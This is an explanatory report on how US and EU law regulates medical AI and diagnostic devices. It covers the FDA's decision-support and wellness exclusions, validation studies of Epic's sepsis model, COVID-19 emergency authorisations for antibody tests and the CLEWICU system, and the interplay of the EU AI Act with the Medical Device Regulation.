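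The policy also covers wearables that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose with sensors such as optical ones. One permitted example is a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to people interested in activity and recovery. The policy does not cover a patch that measures glucose through microneedles, even if its label warns diabetics not to use it, because the needles penetrate the skin.

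The maker must validate readings that look like clinical ones, but its own testing can be enough. The FDA says that falling under the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

A wellness wristband may tell its wearer that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or cite a clinical threshold, since any of these would make the wristband a medical product. The rule discourages people from using it as a medical monitor, but it also means that somebody with dangerously high blood pressure gets a vague message.

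### Three products, step by step

A program that reads a hospital patient's record and shows a nurse the risk of sepsis is a device, and the FDA lists sepsis alarms among its examples. The program probably passes the first criterion if it uses vital signs that staff take at intervals, but it would fail if it used a continuous feed from a bedside monitor. It passes the second because laboratory results and diagnoses are medical information. It fails the third because a risk score for one disease is a specific output. Under the 2026 policy, the FDA would overlook that failure if the program met the fourth criterion, but it does not, because a sepsis warning calls for action within hours or less.

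A program that examines a brain scan to tell whether a clot or bleeding caused a stroke fails the first criterion. The new policy does not apply, because it covers only software that meets the other criteria. But if a radiologist reads the scan and writes down her findings, a program that turns them into a summary and a proposed diagnosis can reach the market without review. The difference is that a person has looked at the image in the second case, though a wrong diagnosis could harm the patient equally in either.

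The four criteria of the decision-support exclusion matter for a general chatbot only if it meets the legal definition of a device. That definition depends partly on whether the maker intends people to use the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions can argue that it has no such intention, even if a user describes chest pain to it. If the company advertises the chatbot as a way for patients to find out what is wrong with them, the software becomes a device. The decision-support exclusion then does not apply because the user is not a professional, and the wellness exclusion does not apply because it covers only software unrelated to diagnosis or treatment.

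If the company sells the same chatbot to doctors, it could meet the third criterion. The fourth is harder to meet because the doctor needs to see the sources behind an answer and know how well the system performs on patients like hers. The FDA's policy does allow software that gives doctors a ranked or single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. A company may therefore avoid review by explaining its system to doctors, or without that explanation if it makes no medical claims.

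### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which had 42% of the US market for hospital record systems in 2024 according to TechTarget, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Four years after the release, the FDA explained why such software is a device. When the agency cleared Bayesian Health's alarm in April 2026, the news service CIDRAP called it the first AI-based early warning system for sepsis to be cleared, which implies that Epic's had not been.

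Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in 2021. They compared its scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, Michigan Medicine. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

The model did badly at telling the two groups apart. Its AUROC was 0.63. This figure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. It gave no alert for 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. It did give alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. The number of patients that staff would have to check for each true case follows from these figures:

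- true cases with an alert: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843
- sensitivity, the share of cases caught: 843 ÷ 2,552 ≈ 33%
- patients to check per true case: 6,971 ÷ 843 ≈ 8.3

An alert on 18% of stays chosen at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance. But clinicians had already recognised many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert is most useful for such patients. Counting only those 183, staff would have checked 38 patients (6,971 ÷ 183) for each one the alert might have helped.

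Eight is also a best case for the workload, because it assumes that staff check each patient only once. If they re-examined a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and that a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina had linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The threshold argument is weak because AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed. The Prisma result deserves more weight, since survival matters more than accuracy, but an association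 at one hospital group could have other causes, such as a wider campaign to treat sepsis sooner.

Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Those codes are imprecise and do not mark the onset that matters to doctors. An FDA reviewer would have had a good chance of catching this, because the agency worked with Bayesian Health to agree on a definition of sepsis.

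2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* describes a later study at Michigan. When the researchers used only the predictions that the model made before doctors showed the first signs of treating sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so part of the model's apparent predictive ability came from the doctors' own judgment.

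### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version is a collection of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes.

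*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the old model running silently alongside it. The new version performed better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. Staff would therefore check roughly four to eight patients per true case, compared with about seven to fourteen using the old model at the same sites.

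Timely warnings would still take a lot of staff time. To find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts, or about two to three hours of work at five minutes per alert. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats, but this does not make any single alert more accurate.

The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded first-hour scores for anyone without a blood count and excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had a usable score. The excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

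A threshold score of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while a score of 37 caught 60% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many of its own cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally, but observe that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

The history supports both sides of the argument over exclusion. Epic replaced its model the year after the Michigan study, without waiting for clearance. A version that each hospital trains on its own records would also be hard to clear, because the model would differ between hospitals. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the evidence against it appeared. No regulator had found the fault, and none told hospitals to switch. Outside researchers do eventually test these tools. A review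 by the hospital group Northwell Health, reported by TechTarget, found 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, but hospitals were already using the tools on the patients in those studies.

### Exempting whole types of device

When the FDA exempts a type of Class II device from the 510(k) requirement, it does not review products of that type before sale, but their makers must still meet the other requirements for devices.

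On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the US health department proposed exempting 83 types of Class II device from FDA review before sale, including several types of AI software for radiology. It argued that the FDA's database contained few reports of harmful events. The department and the FDA withdrew the proposal that April, under the Biden administration, and called its reasoning flawed. Counting reports can miss harm because somebody must first connect the harm with the software. If a program and a radiologist both overlook a tumour, the patient may learn of it a year later, and nobody has a reason to blame the program.

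Harrison.ai later petitioned the FDA for a narrower exemption for radiology software. Under the petition, a company that already had a clearance for one type of product could release further products of that type without a new 510(k). This is a better design than the 2021 list, because the FDA would have examined the company's methods at least once. The proposal's weakness is that a good program for finding broken ribs is little evidence that the same company's program for finding lung nodules works, because performance depends on the algorithm and its data.

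### Licensing the software as a practitioner

US states decide who may practise medicine, and some people want them to use this power for AI. A state would judge whether a system is fit to do some of a clinician's work, rather than whether it is safe enough to sell, and would then supervise the system as it does doctors and nurses.

Utah has gone furthest in practice. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. State law reserves this task for licensed clinicians, but Utah's AI office can relax state rules for a company during a trial. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system issues renewals without a doctor approving each one. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug, though the patient's kidney function or other medicines may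 have changed since.

Utah's waiver covers only Utah's rules, because a state cannot waive federal device law. Under the FDA's reading, software that makes treatment decisions for patients with no professional in between fails the third criterion, so Doctronic's system looks like a device. The federal definition covers any machine or similar article that its maker intends for treating disease, and makes no exception for one that a state has authorised. This is a difficulty for supporters of the state route, who can argue that Congress left the practice of medicine to the states and that a system prescribing under state authority is practising medicine.

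The Cicero Institute, a think tank, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for state legislators, have written model bills for this route. A state that enacted one could decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, what supervision it needs and when it loses its permission, but not whether the FDA also has authority over it. Unless Congress acts or the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules, a company with a state licence could still face federal enforcement.

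One advantage of licensing over a single review before sale is that a state can widen or withdraw permission as experience builds up. But medical boards are used to overseeing individual doctors, whose carelessness harms their own patients, and a fault in one AI system can affect every patient who uses it on the same day.

### Can the clinician check?

One argument for excluding decision support from FDA review is that review would slow updates. Hospital record systems contain thousands of reminders, drug-interaction warnings and standard order sets, and guidelines change often. If each revision needed clearance, patients would get outdated advice, and the FDA would have less time for the products that most need its attention.

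Supporters also argue that a professional stands between the software and the patient. The Federation of American Hospitals' *FAH Comments on FDA CDS Draft Guidance* (2020) made this argument in legal terms against an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance. It argued that because Congress excluded software that supports recommendations, software that "drives" or "guides" a decision should also be excluded, provided that a human makes the decision. The federation had a fair point about the third criterion, because the FDA had read a good deal into it. The argument is weaker against the fourth, in which Congress also required that the human be able to examine the reasons and not rely mainly on the software.

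Clinicians often cannot do that. The FDA warns that over-reliance on automated suggestions leads people to follow bad advice, and also to do nothing when no alert appears. The second error is particularly hard to prevent by reviewing the software's reasoning, because the software makes no recommendation for a patient it misses. At Michigan, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A nurse also cannot tell from a score that the model learned from doctors' own antibiotic orders.

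Hospitals can find such faults more easily than individual clinicians because they can compare a model's scores with what later happened to patients. Small hospitals may have too few cases to do this reliably. If a hospital sees 50 sepsis cases a year and the model catches 30 of them, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and Epic replaced the first version of its sepsis model after four years.

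## Emergency use authorisations during the COVID-19 pandemic

In an epidemic, doctors need new products within weeks, so US law lets the FDA authorise them on weaker evidence than usual for as long as the emergency lasts. The FDA says it issued these emergency use authorisations (EUAs) for more than 600 medical devices during the COVID-19 pandemic, over ten times as many as in all earlier emergencies combined. Few of these devices contained AI, and the best evidence on how the EUA system performs comes from tests for the virus and for antibodies to it.

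### How section 564 works

The FDA's power to issue emergency use authorisations comes from section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. The agency can issue them only after the health secretary declares that circumstances justify doing so. The secretary must base the declaration on a domestic emergency involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, a military emergency, a public health emergency or an identified material threat. A significant potential for any of these emergencies is also sufficient. For COVID-19, the secretary issued a declaration for diagnostic tests on 4 February 2020 and three more by 27 March, covering respirators, other medical devices, and drugs, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page.

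The FDA then decides on each product. It must conclude that:

1. the disease is serious or life-threatening;
2. on all the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing the disease;
3. the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
4. there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

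The second condition departs furthest from ordinary approval. FDA guidance quoted by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) says that "may be effective" calls for a lower level of evidence than the ordinary effectiveness standard. The FDA must consider controlled trials if they exist, but the maker need not have run any. An EUA can rest on less data than a 510(k) clearance, but its review is more relevant because the FDA has to weigh the benefits and risks of the product itself rather than compare it with an older one.

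The FDA attaches conditions to each authorisation. As far as practicable, it must ensure that clinicians and patients are told that the product has only emergency authorisation, what its benefits and risks are, how much remains unknown, and what the alternatives are. Patients must also be told that they can refuse it. Makers must keep records, and harms must be monitored and reported. The FDA may also limit who can distribute or administer the product, restrict advertising, or require the collection of safety and effectiveness data during use. It can waive manufacturing rules, and it must publish its reasons for every authorisation.

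An EUA has no expiry date and ends when the secretary terminates the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation. The FDA can revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria, or for other public health reasons. If an EUA for an unapproved product lasts more than a year, the secretary must tell the maker in writing what obstacles remain to ordinary approval. The statute commits all these decisions to the agency's discretion, which leaves courts little room to review them. Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit requires judicial review, so an EUA barely fits it, although selling the product without one is still unlawful.

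### The shortage of tests in February 2020

Critics of the FDA argue that its insistence on authorisation delayed COVID-19 testing in the first weeks of the pandemic. Large hospital and university laboratories often design tests for their own use, and in normal times the FDA mostly left these tests alone. The secretary's emergency declaration was meant to speed up access, but once it was made, the agency expected these laboratories, which were best able to help, to obtain an EUA before using their own COVID-19 tests.

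Public health laboratories depended on a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that proved unreliable. The FDA did not know how little testing was being done, because it dealt with the developers of authorised tests, not with the laboratories that ran them. It learned from the media that fewer laboratories than expected were testing. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, it found that only seven public health laboratories were using the test, according to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*, an account of a report by the health department's internal watchdog.

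That was 17 days after the declaration. If infections double every three days, they multiply about fifty-fold in 17 days (2^(17/3) ≈ 51). The rule for when review is worthwhile treated the benefit lost per day, B, as constant. In a growing epidemic B rises daily, so a delay that is tolerable for a sepsis alarm can be disastrous for a test.

The critics are right about February, though the FDA was only partly to blame. The requirement would have done far less harm if the CDC's test had worked. But few other laboratories could lawfully offer a test, so a fault in one product delayed testing across the country. In March the FDA allowed more laboratories to use the CDC's kits, and more than 10 million tests had gone out by the third week of the month. FDA Law Blog's *New FDA Policy Significantly Limits Serological Testing* (2020) describes a policy of 16 March that also let laboratories start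 using their own tests 15 days before filing for an EUA and continue while the FDA reviewed the request.

In August 2020 the health department went further and in effect ended FDA review of laboratories' own tests before use, calling the rules duplicative. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kalah Auchincloss, a former deputy chief of staff at the FDA, as calling it "absurd" to think that the change would spur innovation without compromising safety.

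### Antibody tests without review

The policy of 16 March was much looser for antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection in the blood. Antibodies take a week or more to form, so these tests cannot reliably show whether someone is currently infected. A manufacturer could sell one without FDA review if it had validated the test itself, notified the agency, and included a statement that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that its results could not diagnose infection. Many observers saw this as an overcorrection after the failure of the CDC's test, according to Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020).

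Shah and Shuren (2020), in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, gave two reasons for the distinction. Health officials needed early information about how far the virus had spread and whether antibodies gave immunity. The FDA, whose device centre Shuren ran, had also meant the tests to be used only by certified laboratories with the expertise to choose good ones. But manufacturers had no deadline for submitting their data, whereas laboratories with their own virus tests had to file within 15 days.

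The number of antibody tests on the market grew from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April, according to MD+DI, a trade publication. Some of the sellers had previously sold scar lotions or "male enhancement powder", and one falsely claimed to have an EUA. The FDA listed tests on its website once their makers had notified it, and West and colleagues argue that this confused buyers and made unvalidated products seem legitimate. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity (the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative) of 97%. The true figure was close to 20%, so the test would have wrongly flagged about four in five uninfected people.

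Independent evaluations found large differences in test quality. *Evaluation of serological lateral flow assays for severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus-2* compared 20 rapid tests available in April 2020, using 56 blood samples from infected people and 56 from before the pandemic. Sensitivity ranged from 34% to 95% and specificity from 93% to 100%. *Twelve lateral flow immunoassays (LFAs) to detect SARS-CoV-2 antibodies* evaluated a different set of tests, with specificity from 74% to 99%. Their sensitivity ranged from 37% to 79% when patients first sought care. That partly reflects timing, because ten of the 12 tests did better three weeks or more after symptoms began. Neither study drew its tests at random from the US market, but they show that good tests were available and that buyers had no easy way to identify them.

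After a House subcommittee complained about fraud and the lack of review, the FDA reversed the policy on 4 May, seven weeks after introducing it. Manufacturers now had to request an EUA and submit their validation data within ten business days. The FDA required a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 95%, measured on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples. The National Cancer Institute had begun checking tests against its own panel of 30 positive and 80 negative samples. This was the first time the federal government had evaluated tests itself to inform FDA authorisations.

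Shuren and his colleague Timothy Stenzel wrote in February 2021 that "the policy outlined in our March 16 guidance was flawed". In extracts in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), they say that if they had known what they knew by then, they would not have allowed the antibody tests on the market without review. By February 2021 the FDA had taken 225 tests off its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert. According to West and colleagues, it did not recall the tests that buyers already had.

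The FDA's original argument, that early tests helped researchers study the spread of the virus, has some merit. Researchers can correct a survey for a test's errors if they know how often it errs, though individual buyers cannot correct their own results this way. But such a survey needs a few well-measured tests, and the March policy led to more than a hundred whose error rates nobody outside the companies had checked.

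### Why most positive results can be wrong

Even a test that met the FDA's new minimum could mislead people. The share of positive results that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who really have antibodies:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of them (100 people) have had the virus. The test detects 90 of these. It also gives a false positive to 5% of the other 9,900 people, or 495. Only 90 of the 585 positive results, about 15%, are correct. The table repeats the calculation for places with more past infection.

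| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

At 1% prevalence, even 99% specificity would produce slightly more false positives than true ones (99 against 90). Shah and Shuren acknowledged the problem and suggested that some people might need two tests. If two tests with 95% specificity made their mistakes independently, 81 true and about 25 false positives would remain, so 77% of the double positives would be correct. A second test would help much less if both reacted to the same harmless antibody.

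In spring 2020, a false positive from an antibody test could do harm, because someone who wrongly believed they were immune might stop taking precautions. Politicians were describing the tests as a way to reopen the economy, and several governments were considering "immunity passports".

### CLEWICU, an AI system for intensive care

The FDA also used its emergency power to authorise AI software. CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, uses machine learning to predict which intensive care patients will get worse in the next eight hours. One model predicts respiratory failure, meaning the patient will need a breathing tube. The other predicts haemodynamic instability, meaning the patient will need drugs to support blood pressure or the heart.

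The FDA's authorisation letter of 26 May 2020 relied on retrospective clinical validation, which tests a model on stored records, and human factors validation, which examines whether staff can use the product properly. No trial had tested whether patients did better with the product. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), CLEW trained the models on records from two Massachusetts hospitals between 2006 and 2017 and tested them on records from two WakeMed hospitals between December 2019 and March 2020. None of the patients had COVID-19.

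The respiratory model identified 53.7% of the patients who went on to need a breathing tube. Only 4.7% of its alerts were correct, so staff would respond to about 21 alerts for each correct one. For haemodynamic instability, sensitivity was 56.9% and 18.5% of alerts were correct, or about one in five. On 30 June 2020 the FDA agreed to update both sets of figures after corrections to the validation testing, so the final numbers may differ.

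The low share of correct alerts has the same cause as the false antibody results, since few patients need a breathing tube in any given eight hours. False alerts do less harm, though, because they send a nurse to an intensive care patient who is already under close watch. The main danger is that staff tire of the alerts and ignore a true one. The benefit was uncertain, but the FDA suggested that the software might help crowded units set priorities and let clinicians monitor patients from a distance, with less exposure to the virus. These figures made it reasonable to believe that the software "may be effective", but they would not support a much stronger claim.

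The FDA allowed CLEW to supply the software only to facilities with the equipment and training to use it. Hospitals had to make a fact sheet available to patients and report harms, and advertising could not suggest that the software was safe or effective. The agency waived its quality system requirements while the authorisation was in effect. It did not require CLEW to measure the models' accuracy on COVID-19 patients, although section 564 allows it to impose such a condition and the fact sheet warned that the data might not represent these patients.

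In February 2021, CLEW Medical (2021) announced ordinary 510(k) clearance for one of CLEWICU's two models, which predicts haemodynamic instability. The respiratory model, which had the weaker figures, still had only its emergency authorisation at that point. The emergency route had therefore allowed wider use than the ordinary route.

### Leaving emergency status

The EUAs continued after the public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023 because they depend on separate declarations under section 564. Those declarations have lasted nearly seven years. On 29 June 2026, the health secretary determined that circumstances no longer justified them for tests, respirators and other devices. The declarations for these devices will end on 26 December 2026, after 180 days' notice, and the remaining COVID-19 device EUAs will end with them, according to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs)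 for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*.

A maker that wants to keep selling its device must apply through an ordinary route, such as a 510(k). If the FDA accepts the application for review before 26 December, it does not intend to object to continued sales until it decides on the application. Acceptance means only that the application is complete enough to review, so a device can stay on the market for some months after its EUA lapses before the FDA has judged it by the ordinary standard. A maker that has not applied loses its permission to distribute the device.

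Some makers have moved to ordinary clearance just before the deadline. Aptitude (2026) announced a 510(k) clearance in September for a COVID-19 test that it describes as about three times as sensitive as the version with an EUA. SEKISUI Diagnostics (2026) launched a cleared test for COVID-19 and flu in October and offered it to existing customers as a replacement. This evidence is only anecdotal, but the timing is consistent with makers having little reason to pay for a full application while they could keep an EUA for free.

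Products already in hospitals are a further difficulty. Aptitude says customers may use their existing kits until the labelled expiry date. Software has no expiry date, so it runs until somebody switches it off. CLEWICU's fact sheet states that hospitals may no longer use the product once the EUA ends. That rule covers the respiratory model unless CLEW has obtained another authorisation for it or has an application pending.

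### Designing an emergency route

The FDA's March 2020 policy for laboratories is a better model for the next emergency than its strict February rule or the free market in antibody tests. A certified laboratory could start using its test after validating it, but had to submit its data by a set date. Only people able to judge a test could use it without review. The policy had drawbacks, since the watchdog found that the FDA's decisions to increase the supply of tests sometimes reduced accuracy, MedTech Dive reported.

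A small check before sale would have caught the worst antibody tests. A test with a true specificity of 75% would give about 20 false positives on the National Cancer Institute's 80 negative samples. Its chance of giving four or fewer, the most that a 95% standard allows, is a few in a million. The same panel is much less useful for separating good tests from excellent ones. A test with no false positives in 80 samples could still have a true specificity of about 96.3%, and at 1% prevalence only a fifth of its positive results would be correct. A regulator can therefore require a little evidence before sale at little expense, but must collect the rest once the test is in use.

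Such a check is quick only if somebody has already prepared the samples. Shuren and Stenzel wanted the government to build the capacity to evaluate tests before the next outbreak, which would also shorten the delay critics complained of. In November 2026 the FDA finalised guidance that calls for fewer laboratory experiments than before when makers validate tests for new pathogens in an emergency, according to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*.

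The FDA could also improve emergency authorisations by issuing them for a year at a time and renewing them only if the maker supplied new evidence, much as Lee and colleagues propose for ordinary clearances. A single end date might have removed useful products too early, because nobody knew in 2020 how long the pandemic would last. The EU also grants time-limited emergency derogations for AI.

The FDA gave buyers clearer information about CLEWICU than about the antibody tests. As a condition of authorisation, CLEW had to tell buyers that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved the software, and the FDA published the software's weak accuracy figures. For the antibody tests, the FDA published a list of names and left buyers to work out that a listing was not evidence that a test worked.

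The authorisation for CLEWICU did not require data collection, which would have cost little. Hospital records show within eight hours whether a patient needed a breathing tube, so after a few months of use CLEW could have compared its alerts with the outcomes of thousands of patients, including those with COVID-19.

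## AI medical devices under the EU AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation

In the European Union, software like CLEWICU falls under two laws. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, requires makers to show that a device is safe and performs as they claim. A separate regulation, the IVDR, does the same for tests on samples such as blood. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The MDR and the AI Act both use conformity assessment, in which the maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. For most AI devices, the maker needs the agreement of a notified body.

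### When a device becomes a high-risk AI system

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is a high-risk AI system if two conditions hold:

1. The AI is itself the device, or it is a safety component of the device.
2. The device rules require a notified body to assess the device before it goes on sale.

A program that looks for strokes on brain scans meets the first condition because the software is the whole product. AI in an infusion pump is only part of the product, so it meets the condition only if it is a safety component, such as a function that stops a dangerous dose.

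The second condition depends on the device's risk class, which under the MDR is I, IIa, IIb or III. A notified body must assess devices in Class IIa and above. In Class I, the maker assesses the device itself and signs its own declaration, although a notified body still checks a few aspects, such as sterility or the accuracy of a measuring function.

Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation determines the class of most software. Software that gives doctors information for deciding on a diagnosis or treatment is in at least Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa or IIb. All other software is in Class I.

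A sepsis alarm is therefore at least in Class IIa and will be a high-risk AI system. An app that predicts fertile days for couples trying to conceive could be in Class I. Its maker would then certify it without a notified body, so it would not meet the second condition and the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply. By the same reasoning, software that a hospital builds for its own patients under the MDR's in-house rules is not high-risk, because no notified body has to assess it.

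A device's risk class under the MDR therefore determines both whether an outside body must review it and whether the AI Act treats it as high-risk. The maker chooses the class, and if it chooses Class I, nobody has to confirm the choice before patients use the product, although national authorities can challenge it later. Relying on the MDR's classes let the AI Act's drafters avoid creating a second, competing list of dangerous devices. However, Rule 11 bases the class on how badly one decision could harm one patient. It doesn't account for how many people use the software or whether it works worse for some groups than for others, even though unequal performance is one of the AI Act's main concerns.

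### One assessment for both laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a device does not need two separate approvals. The maker follows the MDR's procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it. The maker can put the evidence for both laws in one technical file and sign one declaration of conformity.

The AI Act gives the notified body more to examine. The body can demand access to the data the maker used to train and test the model. If the maker's tests do not convince the body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model, including its parameters. If it refuses a certificate because the training data were inadequate, the maker must retrain the model before applying again.

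The table lists the main additions. The last column refers to a power the EU created in July 2026, which lets the European Commission limit certain AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection.

| Subject | Device rules | What the AI Act adds | Can the Commission limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to health and safety | Risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination | Yes |
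| Data | Clinical evidence that the device performs as claimed | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data, with checks for bias | Yes |
| Records | Technical file and safety reports | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Yes |
| Human oversight | Design that reduces errors in use | Design that lets a person understand, override and stop the system | Yes |
| Accuracy and security | Reliable performance and IT security | Declared accuracy figures, and protection against attacks such as tampering with training data | Yes |
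| Hospitals | Few direct duties | Trained overseers, monitoring, and keeping logs for at least six months | No |
| Incident reports | Death or serious harm to health | Breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | No |

The AI Act and the MDR overlap most in risk management, accuracy and security, so a manufacturer with a good MDR file has already done much of what the AI Act requires there. The MDR has no close equivalent to the AI Act's rules on training data and logs, or to the duties it places on hospitals. Under the data rules, an assessor could have examined the training data of the first Epic sepsis model and found the model's flaws.

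### What the law of July 2026 changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amends the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules have started. It delays those rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

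If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before that date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The rule spares makers from reassessing every old product, but it also rewards a company that certifies a device in July 2028 and then avoids improving it. US makers had a similar reason to avoid improving their devices before the FDA accepted plans for future changes.

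The law also clarifies what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not qualify if its role is unrelated to safety. However, any component whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever its purpose. For example, an AI feature that calculates an infusion pump's dose is still a safety component, but one that dims the pump's screen to save power now clearly is not.

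This change makes no difference to much medical AI, such as stroke detectors and sepsis alarms, because these are devices in their own right and their classification does not depend on whether they are safety components. Another clarification may matter more to makers of simple wearables. A product does not become high-risk merely because a notified body must check it for radio interference that poses no danger to health.

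The most important change for device makers is the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act. It allows the EU to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and if the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties will be limited, for which systems and under what conditions.

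It must do so through delegated acts, secondary legislation that either the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, can block. In May 2026, when the two institutions announced their deal, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reported that the mechanism would instead use implementing acts, which committees of national officials oversee. The change gives Parliament a veto, but each institution has three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not take effect until February 2028, six months before the duties begin.

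Makers therefore have to prepare without knowing which duties will still apply. A company that starts building its logging system in 2026 may learn in 2027 that the MDR's rules are enough. If it waits for the Commission, it may have only a year to build the system and get a notified body's approval.

The July law gave machinery a fuller exemption by moving it from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to Section A products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Almost none of the Act applies to Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU instead writes matching AI requirements into each sector's own law. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for devices.

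The July law requires the new machinery rules to reflect the technical requirements for high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list omits the duties of businesses that use the machines. This omission matters for medical devices because critics of a similar move for devices worry most about the duties of hospitals.

### The December 2025 proposal to revise the device rules

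The European Commission (2025) had already proposed a broader reform of the MDR and IVDR. The proposal describes the device sector as a diverse and innovative driver of economic growth. According to the Deutsche Sozialversicherung (2026), the umbrella body for German social insurers, the reform would change more than three-quarters of the MDR's articles.

Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) summarises the main proposed changes to outside review. Reusable surgical instruments, some software and some other devices would move to a lower risk class. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, at intervals based on risk. They would carry out surveillance audits only every two years, possibly remotely. Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents.

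The evidence rules would also loosen. Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR* notes that makers could use studies published without peer review and rely more on bench tests and computer simulations. They could also use public information to claim that a device is equivalent to a competitor's, without a contract for access to the competitor's technical file. This would bring Europe closer to the chains of equivalence that critics of the FDA's 510(k) process object to. A notified body would still assess the new device itself if it is in Class IIa or above.

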